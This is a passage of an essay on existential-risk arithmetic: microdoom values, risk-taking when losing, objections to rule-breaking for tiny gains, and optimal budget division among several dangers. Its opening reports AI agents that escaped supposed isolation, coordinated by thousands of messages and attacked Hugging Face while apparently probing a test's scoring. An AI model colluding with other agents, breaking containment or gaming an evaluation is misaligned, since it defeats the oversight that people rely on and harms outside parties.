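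Reinforcement learning is now a major stage of AI development. Axios (August 2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. The pause came after OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

That attack also counts against his hope that simple safeguards, such as AI "watchdogs" that look for faults in other systems, might make it too hard for roughly human-level systems to coordinate against people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). During a test of their hacking abilities, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. This shows that isolation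 can fail on a large scale, although METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, which is a long way from trying to take over the world.

Karnofsky hoped that a convincing demonstration of danger would lead governments to monitor AI and enforce safety standards. So far the response in the United States has been weaker. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls and external auditors.

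Someone who shared his outlook in 2023 has reason to be more worried now, but she could become much more worried and still agree that every little bit helps. If her estimated chance of survival fell from 50% to 20%, one bit would still be worth 13 percentage points, compared with 17 before. It would have to fall to about 1% before a bit was worth only one point.

### Why a losing team takes risks

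An American football team that is 30 points behind with eight minutes left needs four touchdowns. Careful plays that gain a few yards at a time will produce one or two at best. A long pass might fail 19 times out of 20, but the team could still win if it completed several in a row. It should throw long passes, even though it will probably lose by more than if it had played carefully.

The earlier model of research quality, with its mean of 50 and spread of 10, gives the same result. The pessimist's threshold for survival was 96. If switching to riskier projects doubles the spread to 20, the pessimist's estimate of survival rises from 1% to 9%. Even if those projects also lower the mean to 40, her estimate rises to nearly 6%.

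The optimist's threshold is 36. For him, the same switch doubles the spread and lowers his estimate from 80% to 67%, because he expects the result to clear the threshold and a wider spread makes falling short more likely. Someone who isn't sure which of them is right should favour the riskier projects only if she is at least 62% confident that the pessimist is right.

Coaches may gamble less than they should. A coach who loses by 14 after steady progress looks better than one who loses by 30 after failed passes. Coaches also want their players fit for the next game. A researcher who needs publications to get her next job has similar reasons to prefer safe projects. If survival is unlikely, funders should be more willing to pay for ambitious projects and more forgiving when those projects fail.

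The comparison works best for research, where a failed project, like a failed pass, does little harm to anyone else. It works less well for a reckless plan to stop dangerous AI, which could injure bystanders or start a war.

### Breaking rules for a small gain

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that people should break ethical rules if doing so adds 0.00001 to the odds of success. The commenter's ideas included unrestrained propaganda and cutting off the supply of computer chips, mainly to buy time. If the figure is a probability, the gain is 10 microdooms, the same as Amina's contribution. Anyone who thinks her career is worthwhile therefore needs to explain why 10 microdooms wouldn't also justify propaganda.

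One reader answered that most people misjudge such small gains, often mistaking harm for benefit or the reverse. The same reader admitted to being badly calibrated about probabilities below 1%.

A person can estimate that her plan would reduce risk when it would probably increase it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that plans which break important rules raise the risk by 50 microdooms on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and that her estimate of her own plan's effect has a typical error of 100. If the effects and the errors are both normally distributed, she should move only a fifth of the way from the average to her estimate. If she estimates that her plan would avert 10 microdooms, she should therefore expect it to add 38, and there is about an 80% chance that it is harmful. Her estimate would have to be above 200 microdooms averted before she could expect the plan to reduce risk.

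Now suppose that ordinary safety work averts 5 microdooms on average and everything else is the same. Amina's estimate of 10 would shrink to 6, but her work would still be worth doing. The same claimed gain leads to opposite conclusions because the two kinds of action usually have different results.

One reason to assume that rule-breaking plans do harm on average is that people can overlook the indirect harm. Yudkowsky's example is robbing a bank to help the poor. Some people immediately think of the chance of getting caught, the cost of insurance and what happens to a society where nobody can trust a bank. Others see only the money reaching the poor, and treat everything else as an objection to judging acts by their consequences. Yudkowsky tells the second group to stop calculating and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

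Yudkowsky's objection to breaking rules when everyone will probably die anyway also applies to buying time by such means. One reply to the commenter, apparently from Yudkowsky, added that such a plan can damage the reputations of people who are gathering resources and watching for better opportunities. The football team throws long passes because they could win the game, but a rule-breaking plan with a claimed gain of 10 microdooms offers nothing comparable. Ladish also wants people to keep playing to win, but says that this doesn't justify carrying out bad plans.

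*Ethical Injunctions* discusses things that people shouldn't do even when doing them seems right. A firm rule has an advantage over the calculation with normal distributions, because that calculation protects only someone who accepts that her plan resembles other people's. A person about to do something terrible for a good cause will often think her plan is an exception.

### Dividing effort among several risks

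The researcher with a gloomy view and a hopeful view is unsure which of two situations she is in, so she adds the gains under each view, weighted by her credence in it. Someone who faces several dangers at once instead multiplies the chances of surviving each one, because humanity has to survive them all. This can reverse the advice about where to work.

Suppose humanity faces two independent dangers, and has a 0.1% chance of surviving the first and a 50% chance of surviving the second. One bit of progress on the first almost doubles the overall chance of survival, while one bit on the second raises it by a third. When the same two figures were rival estimates of the chance of surviving a single danger, nearly all the value came from the 50% case.

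Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, work out how to divide a budget among dangers like these. They point out that raising the chance of surviving one catastrophe from 4% to 9% is better than raising the chance of surviving another from 40% to 80%. The first gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both (9% × 40%), and the second gives 3.2% (4% × 80%).

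A further example appears in the discussion of a forum post by Elga about the study. Three independent disasters have probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, so the overall chance of survival is 2% × 9% × 43%, or 0.077%. Removing one percentage point from each risk in turn has very different effects:

| Risk reduced by one point | Chance of surviving it | Rise in overall survival, as a share | Microdooms averted |
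|---|---|---|---|
| 98% → 97% | 2% → 3% | 50% | 387 |
| 91% → 90% | 9% → 10% | 11% | 86 |
| 57% → 56% | 43% → 44% | 2.3% | 18 |

Some risks also cost more to reduce than others. Let *s<sub>i</sub>* be the chance of surviving risk *i* without any spending, and let *a<sub>i</sub>* be the amount that each million dollars adds to it. Elga and colleagues show that the best allocation depends only on the budget and the ratios *c<sub>i</sub>* = *s<sub>i</sub>* / *a<sub>i</sub>*. The lower the ratio, the more a risk deserves. If the total budget is *T* and the *k* risks with the lowest ratios are worth funding, each of them should get

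*v<sub>i</sub>* = *T* / *k* + (average ratio of the *k* risks − *c<sub>i</sub>*)

and the others should get nothing. To find *k*, include as many risks as possible without giving any of them a zero or negative amount.

Suppose the budget is $100 million, and each million lowers whichever risk it goes to by 0.2 percentage points. The ratios for the three disasters are then 10, 45 and 215. If the third were included, its share would be negative, so only the first two get money. Their average ratio is 27.5, so the first gets 50 + 27.5 − 10, or $67.5 million, and the second gets $32.5 million. This raises the overall chance of survival from 0.077% to 1.03%. An equal split among the three would raise it to only 0.67%, and spending everything on the worst risk to 0.85%.

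The result assumes that a percentage point is as easy to gain at 2% as at 43%. But on the logistic curve, a project that adds one bit gains about 2 points at 2% and 17 points at 43%. A bit on the worst risk raises the overall chance of survival by 96%, and a bit on the mildest raises it by 40%. If a bit is equally hard to gain on every risk, the worst risk still comes first, but its advantage shrinks from more than twentyfold to about 2.4 times.

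### How people divide the money

Elga and colleagues tested whether people find the best allocation on their own. In the first experiment, 783 Americans each imagined running an organisation that reduces existential risk. They had $100 million to divide among three risks, and saw how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce that likelihood. Each person did six such tasks from a set of 120.

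The participants spread the money too evenly. They rightly gave more to risks that were cheap to reduce, but they didn't give enough to those that humanity was least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule to the answers, with separate weights for the chance of survival and for how much the money helps. The weight people gave to how much the money helps was about four-fifths of the weight that best matched the ideal allocations, but the weight they gave to the chance of survival was only about a quarter of the best-matching weight.

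A second experiment tested whether the participants were just bad at the arithmetic. It described the same tasks in terms of the chance of avoiding each disaster, and told one group by what factor the full budget would multiply that chance, which is the information that matters most. Both groups (797 and 492 people) divided the money in much the same way as before. The multiplying factor may even have confused people, since 59% of those who were given it failed a test of attention and understanding, compared with about 34% of the others. The results include only those who passed.

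Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision makers several complete budgets, each with its total effect on the chance of survival, instead of a list of projects and their individual effects. They haven't tested this. Their participants were members of the public, and policymakers might do better.

The tasks used much higher risks than most people expect in reality. A commenter on the forum post objected that when every risk is below about 10%, the gains from reducing each one nearly add up, so a donor can simply choose the project that removes the most risk per dollar. Elga agreed that the difference is modest in that case. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small reduction in the first is worth 10% more than an equal reduction in the second. If the chances are 80% and 99%, it is worth 24% more.

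How much this matters to Amina depends on how likely she thinks humanity is to survive AI. By Ord's estimates, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving AI and a 97% chance of surviving engineered pandemics. If those are the only dangers, and her work lowers pandemic risk by 10 microdooms, it lowers the overall risk by 9. Lowering AI risk by 10 microdooms would lower the overall risk by 9.7, so she has little reason to switch. But if humanity has only a 1% chance of surviving AI, her pandemic work lowers the overall risk by just 0.1 microdooms. She should then stay in pandemic preparedness only if she can reduce pandemic risk at least 97 times as much as she could reduce AI risk.
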